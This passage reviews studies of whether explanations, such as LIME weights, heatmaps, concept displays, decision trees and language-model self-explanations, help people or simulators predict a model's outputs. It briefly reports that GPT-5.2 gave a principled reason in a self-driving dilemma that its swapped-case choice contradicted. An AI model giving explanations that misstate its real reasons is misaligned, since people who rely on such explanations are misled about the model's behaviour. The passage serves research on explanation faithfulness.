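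But the largest gains are hard to interpret because the published prompts for GPT-5-mini do not include the passage. So an explanation that quotes or paraphrases the passage gives the simulator information it needs to answer the second question, whether or not it reveals anything about the model. In one example, the second question is when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The chain of thought includes a remark that the passage contains no such office, from which the simulator can easily guess that the model will call the question unanswerable. This is close to leakage, even though the explanation was written for a different question.

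Other results in the paper support this reading. Even a randomly chosen sentence produced a gain of 4.5 points for Llama. When GPT-5-mini was given a chain of thought from one of the other two models, the average gain fell only from 21.5 points to 19.6, so about nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote it. But missing text can't explain everything, because the rewritten explanations often repeated the facts in the quoted sentence and still helped very little. The gain also depended on the simulator. Llama's most influential sentence produced a gain of 16.9 points with GPT-5-mini as the simulator and 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1.

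Hong and Roth also ran a test in which the predictor had the passage. They trained a small language model to imitate each of the three models, either from answers alone or from answers and explanations. The small model then answered new questions without seeing any explanations, so this test was closer to forward simulation. Training on the most influential sentence now made almost no difference (−1.0, 0.0 and +0.2 points). Training on chains of thought still helped, by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. This gain does not show that the small model learned anything specific to the model it was imitating, because worked reasoning may have made it better at reading comprehension in general.

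### Predictions about similar cases

Mayne and colleagues avoided the missing-passage problem by always giving the simulator the full input. They turned table entries into short descriptions of, for example, a patient or an employee, and asked 18 language models for a yes/no prediction and an explanation. Five language models then served as simulators, predicting the original model's answer for a similar case with and without the explanation. In six of the seven datasets, the similar case was another entry from the same table that differed from the first in at most two features. In one of these six, the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, as in Hase and Bansal's income data. The seventh dataset consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

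Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The paper also divides each gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% without explanations to 82.1% with them, a reduction of about 35% in errors. This is the clearest evidence that self-explanations contain useful information. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases and a proper baseline, and leakage was limited because the explanation was about a different case whose answer the simulator already had.

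It is less clear how much of that information is specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements gave about nine-tenths of the normalised gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply. Those reasons may still have described the original model correctly, since models trained on similar text probably weigh symptoms and salaries in similar ways. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining tenth, which was statistically significant for every family of models, as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

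Explanations helped partly by correcting the simulators' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When a model's answer stayed the same, the five simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. People may not share this tendency, in which case they would gain less. The two most accurate simulators gained only about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

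For one family of models, the explanation meant for users, which averaged 135 words, helped the simulators more than the full reasoning, which averaged 722. Some explanations were also misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

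### What this means for the older results

All of these tests on altered inputs let the simulator read the explanation while predicting, so the right comparison is Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, where LIME, rules and prototypes produced an average gain of 6.1 points, rather than their forward test, where the average was about zero. Hong and Roth's participants gained 2 points from prose, and Mayne and colleagues' simulators gained 4 to 11 points. On these figures, explanations in words do not clearly beat the older kinds.

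The comparison is rough because almost everything else differed too. Hase and Bansal's classifiers had each learned one narrow task and always gave the same output for the same input. A language model may give different answers to the same question. It also draws on general knowledge that its users partly share, so they can often guess its answer without help. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that asking a language model for an explanation can also change its answers, while LIME does not change the classifier.

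The results count against the idea that format was the only obstacle, because people who read GPT-4's reasons in plain English should then have improved by much more than a few points. But the results don't show that prose wouldn't have helped Hase and Bansal's users, who never saw any. A direct test would give one group of people LIME's weights as a list and another group the same weights as sentences. Hong and Roth's comparison of templates and rewritten text comes closest to this, but its reader was GPT-5-mini, and the more natural wording did worse.

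## Why the type of data matters

LIME assigns a weight to each part of an input, such as a column of a table, a word of a review or a patch of a photograph. In a forward test, a weight helps only if the user can find the same feature in the next input and the feature still pushes the prediction in the same direction. These conditions are much easier to meet with tables than with photographs. But some of the largest measured gains come from photographs, so the type of data can't be the whole explanation.

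### Columns, words and patches

Every income record has the same named columns, so a user who learns from one record that a high level of education pushed the classifier towards "over $50,000" can look up education in any other record. The same columns also recur across explanations. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, users studied 16 explained examples, and LIME listed five features for each, giving 80 weights in total. If a record had 12 columns, each would appear in six or seven of the 16 explanations on average, often enough for a user to notice a pattern.

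With reviews, those 80 weights apply to words from a vocabulary of thousands. A rare word such as "bittersweet" may not appear in any test review. Common words recur, but their effect depends on the words around them, as with "not" in "not bad".

Context matters in tables too. The effect of age on the output may depend on occupation, and the income classifier was a neural network that could learn such combinations.

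Each column in a table holds one named attribute, but a patch of a photograph has no name and no matching patch in the next photograph. The same spot may show snow in one picture and fur in another, so the user has to recognise what the patch contains and then decide what about it matters. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ear, the user can't tell from the heatmap whether the ear's colour, shape, texture or size mattered.

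### LIME on incomes and reviews

LIME's gains of 11 points on incomes and 1 point on reviews fit this account, but the comparison is only suggestive. The margins of error are wide enough for the true gains to be equal. Hase and Bansal also used different classifiers, a small network with two hidden layers for incomes and a network that processes words in sequence for reviews. If the review classifier behaved less regularly, people would have found it harder to predict in any format.

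Users also started from a higher baseline on the income data, which if anything makes the contrast slightly more impressive, because they had fewer mistakes left to correct.

Of the other four explanation methods, anchors and decision-boundary paths worked better on tables, but prototypes and the Composite display had slightly larger gains on reviews. If the type of data were the main obstacle, all four should have worked better on tables. Averaged over all five methods and weighted by number of responses, the gain was 4.4 points on the tabular income data and 1.8 on reviews, a difference well within the margins of error.

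The counterfactual test may also have put explanations of reviews at a disadvantage. Hase and Bansal concede that no real film review would use the wording their edits produced. The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its response to "vibrant with devoid events" may follow no pattern that an explanation of the original review could convey. Changing an entry in an income record more often produces a record that could describe a real person. A cleaner experiment would show one group income records as tables and another group the same records as short paragraphs, using the same classifier for both.

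### Six heatmaps on three image tasks

The most thorough test with photographs is still the one by Colin and colleagues. They recruited 1,150 people online, and 723 passed the screening, which included a practice round, a quiz on the instructions and test pictures whose answers were still on the screen. Each person did three rounds of one task in one condition. In each round, they studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its output for seven new ones. People given heatmaps saw them only while studying. The five studied photographs stayed available during the test so that poor memory would not hide what people had learned.

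In the first task, participants predicted the output of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. The researchers had trained it on photographs that led it to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The second classifier sorted leaves into two plant families, which the researchers chose because the outline of the leaf doesn't distinguish them. The third was a standard image network that distinguished red foxes from kit foxes, a pair it often confuses. The researchers balanced the husky and fox photographs so that the classifier was right on half of them. They didn't do this for the leaves because they expected few participants to know any botany.

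The table gives accuracy in the final round.

| Heatmap | What it measures | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated map | How eye-catching each area is | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Saliency | How strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Gradient × Input | That response, multiplied by the pixel's value | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |
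| Integrated gradients | Responses added up on the way from a black picture | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | The response averaged over 80 noisy copies | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | The fall in the output when a patch covers the area | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | Activity in a late layer of the network, weighted by its effect on the output | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict the classifier's output on huskies and wolves over the three rounds. Saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients significantly helped on leaves, and no method had a significant effect on foxes. About 30 people per condition answered 21 questions each, so the margin of error on a difference is at least 5 points. A small benefit on foxes is therefore still possible, but the results rule out one as large as Grad-CAM's 21 points on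 huskies.

Colin and colleagues conclude from the unrelated map that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The average scores on huskies and foxes fit this conclusion, but on leaves the unrelated map did slightly better than no map.

Saliency was one of the two worst methods on huskies and one of the best on leaves. The researchers suspect that this depends on the size of the features the classifier uses. Saliency breaks a large area such as a snowy background into scattered dots, while Grad-CAM and Occlusion blur fine details such as the veins or the edge of a leaf. They also say that people seem to need more time to learn from coarse maps of leaves. But people who saw Grad-CAM scored 81.9% after the first round and 82.4% after the last, which doesn't fit that suggestion well.

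Using photographs does not by itself stop explanations from helping, because a photograph can contain features that people can name, much like the columns in a table. When a heatmap marks the background of a wolf picture, for example, anyone can see that the background is snow and look for snow in the next picture.

### Three possible causes of the failure on foxes

Colin and colleagues then tested three explanations of why heatmaps helped on two tasks and not on the third.

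The heatmaps of foxes might have been less faithful. Their scores on the usual pixel-deletion test were not unusually low, however, and on the other two tasks some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. Two other measures of faithfulness predicted usefulness no better, but none of these measures is reliable enough to rule out lower faithfulness as a cause.

The fox heatmaps were no more complicated than the others, so complexity probably doesn't explain the fox results. The researchers measured complexity by how far JPEG, a standard image format, could compress each heatmap, because simpler pictures make smaller files. The simplest heatmaps were the most useful on huskies and wolves, but the result on leaves was inconclusive.

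The third possibility was that the highlighted parts looked the same in both classes. If a heatmap marks the ears of a red fox and the ears of a kit fox, the user learns that ears matter but not whether the classifier responds to their width, colour or pointedness. To measure this similarity, the researchers cut out the areas each method marked as most important and compared them between classes with LPIPS, a program that approximates human judgements of how alike two pictures look. Higher scores mean greater similarity. The correlations in the table follow from the paper's published scores but do not appear in the paper.

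| Task | Similarity of highlighted areas | Correlation with usefulness over the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.24 to 0.31 | −0.97 |
| Leaves | 0.28 to 0.44 | −0.62 |
| Foxes | 0.38 to 0.41 | −0.31 |

Across all 18 combinations of method and task, the correlation is about −0.75. Colin and colleagues conclude that heatmaps show people which areas a classifier used but not what it detected there, and that when those areas look similar enough, a heatmap may not help, however faithful and simple it is.

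### How strong the case for "where but not what" is

The correlation within the husky task supports the idea, because the classifier and photographs stayed the same while the methods varied. For the other tasks, six methods are too few to distinguish the correlation from chance. The paper's data also contain a counterexample to the proposed threshold. Integrated gradients helped significantly on leaves, even though the areas it marked had a similarity of 0.411, higher than for any method on foxes.

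The main weakness is that heatmaps failed on only one task out of three, so anything peculiar to the foxes could be the cause. The researchers chose these foxes because the network kept confusing them, and showed equal numbers of its right and wrong outputs. The network's mistakes may not follow any rule simple enough to learn from 15 photographs, in which case no explanation would have helped. Running SimEval on the same photographs and heatmaps would be one way to test this.

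People also misread heatmaps when it is clear what the highlighted part of an image is. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, people used heatmaps to judge whether a photograph or the caption written across it mattered more to a network. For pictures of cabs, the photograph mattered more, but people thought the caption did or saw no difference, depending on the network. On Baer and colleagues' curves, even a correct heatmap didn't show which shape meant which class. Some people worked this out from the examples, but others never did.

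In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024), one of Colin's co-authors, offers two possible reasons for the failure. Heatmaps may leave out what the network detects in the areas they highlight, or networks may rely on features people wouldn't think to look for, so that even a good description would make little sense to them. To reduce the mismatch with human vision, Fel trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, and their accuracy also rose. Because this changes the classifier, it doesn't show whether better explanations would help with existing ones.

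### Showing people the "what"

If the missing "what" is the problem, then supplying it should help on the foxes. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, tried this on the same three tasks. CRAFT is a method for finding concepts, meaning visual patterns that a network responds to and a person can recognise. It cuts many crops from pictures that the network puts in one class and records the network's internal activity for each crop in a table $A$. It then splits that table into two smaller ones:

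$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\mathsf{T}} \rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each crop expresses it. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so the method has to build each crop by adding concepts together, which tends to produce patterns that people find meaningful. To find out which concepts matter, CRAFT varies the strength of each concept at random and measures how much the output changes. It presents a concept as a set of crops that express it strongly, with a heatmap of where it occurs.

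In one example, a network labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks the parts of the picture that mattered to the label. CRAFT's crops suggest that the network matched the astronaut's suit to ski trousers and the ground to dirt, both of which are common in pictures of people with shovels.

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison with their own method, which picks out the few internal features that are enough to reproduce the network's output. For each feature, the method blurs one region of the picture after another until the feature switches off, then draws a box around the region responsible. The researchers recruited 531 people, of whom 465 passed the screening. The leaf photographs were no longer available, so they used photographs of otters and beavers instead.

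Both papers also tested ACE, an older method that groups similar image segments into concepts. The table gives accuracy in the final round. The first three columns of figures come from the CRAFT paper and the last three from the VisionLogic paper.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% | 70.3% | 92.2% | 84.1% |
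| Unrelated map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% | 70.0% | 92.9% | 79.2% |
| ACE | 72.7% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 74.6% | 90.5% | 76.2% |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 85.1% | 89.4% | 53.3% | | | |
| CRAFT | 95.5% | 85.5% | 49.4% | 65.3% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| VisionLogic | | | | 91.0% | 99.2% | 82.9% |

In the CRAFT paper, concepts raised accuracy on huskies and wolves by up to 33 points, much more than any heatmap had. On leaves, they did only slightly better than the best heatmap. On foxes, where heatmaps were supposed to fail because they lacked a "what", people did worse with each of the three concept displays than with no explanation. This counts against the simple form of the idea but doesn't refute it, because people may still be unable to tell from crops of fox ears which property of the ears matters.

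Fel and colleagues took their baseline from Colin and colleagues' experiment, so the groups they compared had not been assigned to conditions in the same experiment. Geng and colleagues ran new groups for every condition, and CRAFT's advantage disappeared. On huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT scored 7.7 points lower over the three rounds than people who saw nothing, with a margin of error of about 10 points, calculated from the published variances. The original gain was about 33 points, so chance can't account for the difference between the two results.

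This may be because Geng and colleagues showed all three concept methods as boxes drawn on the photographs. If CRAFT was useful because of its sets of crops, boxes would have shown people where a concept was but not what it was. But VisionLogic was also shown as boxes, and on huskies and wolves it beat every other condition, including the one without explanations. That gain seems to come from marking the right place, which is all people need on this task. In both papers the researchers' own method performed best, so an independent comparison would be useful.

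On otters and beavers, VisionLogic did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not significantly better than no explanation, perhaps because people without explanations already scored about 90%. On foxes, no method beat the no-explanation baseline. VisionLogic averaged 1.9 points below it, give or take about 5 points, which leaves little room for a useful gain. The fox task used different photographs from Colin and colleagues' original, and the classifier's answers on them must have been much easier to predict, because people without explanations scored 84.1% in the final round, against 58.8% in the original.

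### When the concepts have names

CRAFT and VisionLogic don't name their concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations that do. These explained a scene classifier by giving weights to named objects, so that a bed counted 4.2 towards "bedroom" and a coffee table 1.5 against it. This turns a photograph into something like a row of a table, with a column for each object.

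Participants ticked the listed objects they could see in each of ten photographs, and the interface added up the ticked objects' weights for four possible scenes. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks led to the classifier's actual output, so someone who recognised every object would have scored 100%. The scene with the highest total matched the classifier's output 64.8% of the time with a list of eight objects and 63.6% with a list of 32. A comparison group that saw only example pictures of each scene predicted the output correctly 60.0% of the time. The 125 participants were divided among four conditions, so a difference of 5 points could easily be chance.

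The explanations were accurate for these photographs and the computer did the sums, so people's errors came from identifying the objects. People ticked 72% of the objects present in a photograph when the list had eight entries, and 57% when it had 32. Tabular data doesn't require this step, because an income record already states the person's age and occupation.

The choice of names is also less objective than it looks. Researchers find the weights using a second set of photographs in which people have labelled the objects, and the result depends heavily on which set they use. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the same classifier's "hockey arena" went with grandstands, goals and ice rinks when they used one set, but with playthings and roads when they used another.

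### Features that share the same pixels

Marking a region of an image can't separate features that occupy the same pixels. To illustrate this, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, designed pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The position of the legs defined the animal, but the researchers made colour and block shape informative too. They trained a network on the pictures, then changed one attribute at a time to check that it relied on all three and not consistently on the background or the animal's posture.

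Participants judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the network. This task directly tests whether people have found the "what", though it is not a simulation test. One group saw concepts, displayed as rows of pictures with regions highlighted. Another saw counterfactual pictures, in which an animal gradually changed until the network's output flipped. A comparison group saw only a grid of pictures sorted by the network's output. The table gives the share of correct judgements among the 192 people whose answers the researchers kept.

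| Display | All five | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactual pictures | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

People who saw concepts scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. The highlighting usually covered the whole animal, and one participant wrote that the reason "could be because of color, shape or rotation". About four in five wrongly decided that the background mattered.

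The counterfactual pictures conveyed more because a viewer can see an animal turn from blue to red while its outline stays recognisable. They significantly improved people's judgements of legs and colour, though not their overall score compared with the grid. The background also changed very slightly, and of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 wrongly concluded that the network used the background.

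## Remembering an explanation and applying it

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, users had to work out a general rule from 16 explanations, remember it once the explanations were gone, and decide how it applied to each new case. Some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

In the round without explanations, users also had to remember the same 16 cases and their outputs, so a heavy memory load does not by itself explain why the explanations did little to help. The explanations must have added more than people could remember. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) compares explanations by how many numbers a reader has to remember. A global explanation with $n$ weights requires $n$ numbers, however many cases the reader studies. A set of $N$ local explanations with $n$ weights each requires $N \times n$ numbers, or 80 for someone who saw 16 LIME explanations with five weights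 each.

Bo and colleagues propose a compromise in which the reader first learns the weights for ordinary cases, then only how the weights differ for other cases. An explanation of house prices might add $17,000 per bathroom for ordinary houses and a further $51,000 per bathroom for large ones. The designers leave out differences too small to matter.

### Attempts to reduce the load

Several later studies made remembering easier. Colin and colleagues left the studied photographs on the screen during the test, and heatmaps helped on two of their three tasks. Arora and colleagues responded to reports from Hase and Bansal's users by alternating training and test reviews, but explanations still did not improve people's guesses. Arora and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in which people predicted how a program would answer questions about pictures. Heatmaps were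 available throughout that test and still did not help. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) kept Hase and Bansal's four phases, gave people 20 examples to study, and found no overall benefit, though scores varied widely between people.

Arora and colleagues' editing task shows more directly what people retained. While people could see the linear model's word weights, they flipped its label 29 percentage points more often than the group without explanations. On the test reviews, without the weights, their advantage was 2.6 points, with an interval that included zero. The group that had seen the cue list for BERT kept far more of its advantage, which fell from 25.6 points to 18.7 on the test reviews.

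People seem to have remembered the cue list. About 17% of the words or phrases they inserted during training contained a cue word, and about 18% did during the test, when they could no longer see the list. The loss with word weights is harder to interpret, because even someone who remembered every highlight would meet different words in the next review.

### Trees and weights, on the screen and from memory

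Bin Rawshan and colleagues measured this most directly, by testing the same people with and without the explanation in view. Their 340 participants worked with a neural network that used six attributes to classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The researchers called the categories "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people would not rely on prior knowledge of either subject. Another 300 people had failed the screening questions, so the results describe people who understood the display.

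One group saw a decision tree, a flowchart that checks one attribute at a time. A participant in a preliminary study, following a tree aloud, noted that the alcohol was above 11, the vinegar taint below 0.56 and the sulphates above 0.5, and concluded that the wine was Type 2. A second group saw a list of weights to multiply by the attribute values before adding up the results. A third saw a tree on some trials and weights on others. The trees had two or three levels, and the lists had three or six non-zero weights. On the test items, each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time.

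Each participant did 40 forward trials, with feedback on the network's output after each, and then 40 counterfactual trials without feedback. The paper reports 27,600 trials, although 340 people doing 80 each makes 27,200.

The table shows the reported forward accuracies for trees and weights. The last column estimates how often people drew the right conclusion from the explanation, using the earlier formula for faithfulness with $q = 0.9$. That estimate is not in the paper, and it assumes that people relied only on the explanation.

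| Explanation | Data | Accuracy | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, on the screen | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 86% |
| Tree, from memory | Mushrooms | 63.9% | 67% |
| Tree, on the screen | Wine | 74.8% | 81% |
| Tree, from memory | Wine | 63.9% | 67% |
| Weights, on the screen | Mushrooms | 65.6% | 70% |
| Weights, from memory | Wine | 72.3% | 78% |

People scored 15 points lower on mushrooms and 11 points lower on wine when the tree was removed. A drop that large could shrink a substantial benefit to one that Hase and Bansal's experiment had little chance of detecting. It also occurred under fairly easy conditions, because people had only one tree to learn and saw it repeatedly.

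When the explanation consisted of weights, accuracy did not differ significantly between trials that showed it and trials that didn't. The researchers conclude that people internalise weights more easily than rules. But people would also score about the same on both kinds of trial if they ignored the weights and learned from the feedback. The study had no group that never saw an explanation, so its results can't distinguish these possibilities or show how much either type of explanation helped.

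In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) recruited 335 people to predict a classifier's outputs from five attributes in data on wine, forests or incomes. Some saw LIME or SHAP scores as bars for and against each output, others saw only the bars in favour, and a comparison group saw no explanations. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted 18 outputs with their explanations and 18 without. When predicting without explanations, people who had trained with them generally did better than people who had never seen any, though which differences were statistically significant varied by dataset.

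This is good evidence that people can retain and use something from local explanations of tabular data, so memory is not a complete barrier. The size of the benefit is less certain, partly because the researchers assigned only about one person in seven to the group without explanations, which would be about 16 people per dataset. Also, the bars for and against an output usually reveal it, so for many people the 18 test cases with explanations were extra labelled examples, which the comparison group did not get.

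### One sum done two ways

In the preliminary study for the experiment with trees and weights, 24 students thought aloud as they worked. Some of those who saw weights tried to do the arithmetic. Here is an invented example using three of the wine attributes, where a positive total means Type 2.

| Attribute | Value | Typical range | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 11.2 | 9.3 to 12.0 | +30 | +336 |
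| Vinegar taint | 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.745 | −100 | −60 |
| Sulphates | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.85 | +80 | +48 |
| Fixed adjustment | | | | −320 |
| Total | | | | +4 |

The exact answer is Type 2, but by a small margin. Someone who rounds the alcohol to 11 gets 330 instead of 336, which makes the total −2 and the answer Type 1. The students did round, and one said "the exact math involved is too complicated for me" and found it hard to decide when the total was near zero.

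Other students skipped the multiplication. They noted which attributes counted for and against Type 2, then looked at the bars that showed whether each value was high or low. In the example, alcohol is fairly high, which favours Type 2. Vinegar taint is slightly high and sulphates are slightly low, and both favour Type 1. Counting the attributes gives Type 1, by two to one, but someone who has learned from earlier wines that alcohol matters most will correctly say Type 2. This shortcut avoids the rounding problem because it doesn't involve subtracting one large number from another, but it requires a sense of how much each attribute matters, which the students got partly from feedback. One realised after seeing an answer that sulphates mattered more than expected.

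### A simulated participant

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then built CoXAM, a computer model of a person doing these tasks, to estimate which methods people used. The model works through each forward trial in three stages.

The first is memory. The model stores each weight, and each part of a tree, as a separate item. An item $i$ has an activation, which rises each time the person reads or recalls it and fades with time:

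$$A_i = \ln\Bigl(\sum_j \Delta t_{ij}^{-0.5}\Bigr) - m_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta t_{ij}$ is the time since the $j$th use, $m_i$ is the number of details that don't match what the person is trying to recall, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The person recalls the item with the highest activation, but only if that activation exceeds a retrieval threshold. Ignoring noise and mismatches, a cut-off that someone read twice, 25 and 100 seconds ago, has an activation of $\ln(0.2 + 0.1) = -1.2$. A cut-off read only once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of $\ln(0.1) = -2.3$. With a retrieval threshold of −2, the person remembers the first but not the second. Noise can also give the wrong item the highest activation. One student remembered a cut-off of 0.56 when the right one was 0.72.

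In this model, forgetting one part of an explanation does more harm with a tree than with a list of weights. To follow a two-level tree from memory, a person has to recall an attribute, a cut-off and a branch at each level, and then the final label. If each of those seven recalls succeeds 95% of the time, the person recalls everything needed about 70% of the time, or 60% for a three-level tree. A forgotten weight removes one term from a sum. In the experiment, however, the complexity of the explanations made no significant difference, which is some evidence against this account.

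In the second stage, the person turns the evidence into an answer. For weights, the strength of the evidence is the size of the total divided by the combined size of its parts:

$$|e| = \frac{\left|\sum_r w_r x_r\right|}{\sum_r |w_r x_r|}, \qquad P(\text{Type 2}) \approx \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2ae/\nu^2)}$$

$e$ has the same sign as the total, $a$ is how much effort the person makes, and $\nu$ is how noisy their thinking is. The formula approximates a process in which noisy evidence builds up until it is strong enough for a decision. For the wine in the table, counting the adjustment as one of the parts, $e$ is 4/764, or about 0.005. If $2a/\nu^2$ is 20, the person answers "Type 2" 53% of the time, little better than chance. For a wine with 12% alcohol, a vinegar taint of 0.35 and sulphates of 0.80, the total is +69 and the person answers "Type 2" 85% of the time.

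The third stage is the choice of method. Each method has a value equal to the chance that it gives the right answer minus a cost for the time it takes:

$$V = P(\text{correct}) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

The model allows one second for reading each number and two for each step of mental arithmetic. The weight on each second, $\gamma$, differs from person to person. A small neural network, trained by trial and error on other datasets, learns to choose methods with a high value. With the explanation on the screen, the simulated participants got 75.5% of wines right in 11.2 seconds with the shortcut and 72.1% in 8.7 seconds with the tree. The tree is therefore the better choice for anyone who would give up more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a second. The researchers use this to explain why simulated participants who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the tree, despite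 its slightly lower accuracy on wine.

### What the simulation adds to the observations

The researchers measured accuracy in their main study and heard students describe their methods in the preliminary one. They did not observe which method anyone used on a given trial of the main study, so the next table gives estimates from simulated participants.

| Method | Mushrooms: on the screen | From memory | Wine: on the screen | From memory |
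|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the tree | 74.6% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 65.5% |
| Approximate arithmetic | 64.6% | 60.9% | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| Shortcut without arithmetic | 49.4% | 56.1% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

Approximate arithmetic does no better than guessing on wine, which fits the rounding problem in the worked example. The researchers also attribute this result to the larger numbers. The shortcut does almost as well on wine after the weights disappear. But the simulated user takes only the sign of each weight from the explanation and adjusts the weight's size after each piece of feedback, so that success comes partly from learning from the network's outputs.

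The simulation closely matched average accuracy in the 12 forward conditions, with a correlation of 0.91 and a typical error of 1.8 points. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had fitted three settings to each participant's 40 answers. It shows that people could have reasoned this way, but other accounts might fit as well.

In the counterfactual trials, people had to flip the network's output by changing one attribute as little as possible. On wine they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. On mushrooms the difference was not significant. These scores are not comparable with Hase and Bansal's counterfactual results, where a random guess would be right half the time.

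When the weights are on the screen, people can calculate the size of the edit by division. In the worked example, the total is +4 and each percentage point of alcohol adds 30, so lowering the alcohol by slightly more than 0.13 percentage points should flip the output. With a tree, people usually moved an attribute just past a cut-off. In the simulation, edits of this kind to wines flipped the tree's own output 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. Many people may therefore have applied the tree correctly and still failed. The tree and the network agreed on 90% of unedited wines, but that is weak evidence about wines just past a cut-off, where a tree and a network are most likely to disagree.

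Some students in the preliminary study just repeated an edit they had made before, such as raising the alcohol. The simulation estimates that this happened in about 43% of counterfactual trials with trees, and that on wine it worked less than a quarter of the time. The researchers heard people describe this habit, but the 43% is an inference, because the record does not show whether someone who raised the alcohol twice in a row was repeating the edit or had worked it out again. The simulation also fitted these trials less well, with a correlation of 0.72. People never found out whether their edits had worked, so they had little reason to abandon a bad habit.

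### When the whole sum is on the screen

Forgetting can't explain failures that occur while people can still see the explanation. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people using LIME's weights scored 30 points below a program given the same weights. Many of Baer and colleagues' participants stayed near chance with fully correct heatmaps in front of them.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of this problem. For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people online and used a linear model that priced New York apartments. One version of the model used two features and another used eight, and the researchers chose the main apartments so that both versions gave the same rounded price. Some people saw the model's weights, others saw only its predictions, and a comparison group had no model.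 After ten practice apartments, people guessed what the model would predict for new ones.

The two-feature model predicted an apartment's price by adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracting $260,000. For an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet, the predicted price is $700,000 + $1,140,000 − $260,000 = $1,580,000. The weights described the model exactly and stayed on the screen, so anyone who did the sum would have known the model's prediction.

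People who saw the two weights came closest to the model's prices, while those who saw all eight did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. People who saw all eight weights may have done badly partly because the eight-feature model lowered the price for each additional room, which the researchers think they may have taken for a mistake.

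This result does not transfer directly to classifiers, because the model predicted prices rather than classes. A price guess that is off by $200,000 is a large error, but someone predicting a classifier's output needs only a rough total that falls on the right side of zero. That may be why Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between three weights and six.

A pilot for the third experiment suggests that people can also remember two weights. Participants estimated what each apartment had sold for before they saw the model's prediction for it. Those who had seen the two-feature model's weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the weights and were already using them to make their own estimates.

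Displaying the weights also seems to have drawn attention away from the apartments. One test item had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. In their own estimates of the apartment's value, people who could see the weights corrected less for this high price than people who couldn't. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual layout removed most of that difference. People who saw no weights guessed too low when predicting the model's price, apparently because they assumed the model would adjust for the odd layout.

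## Learning from the model's outputs instead of its explanations

Besides the explanations, people in a simulation test have some knowledge of the subject and have usually seen some of the classifier's outputs. An explanation can therefore be true, relevant and easy to remember and still not improve their predictions, because it repeats what they already know.

Hase and Bansal showed users the classifier's outputs in every condition, so we can't tell from their experiment how much people learned from the outputs or how much was left for explanations to add.

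### Ignored or redundant

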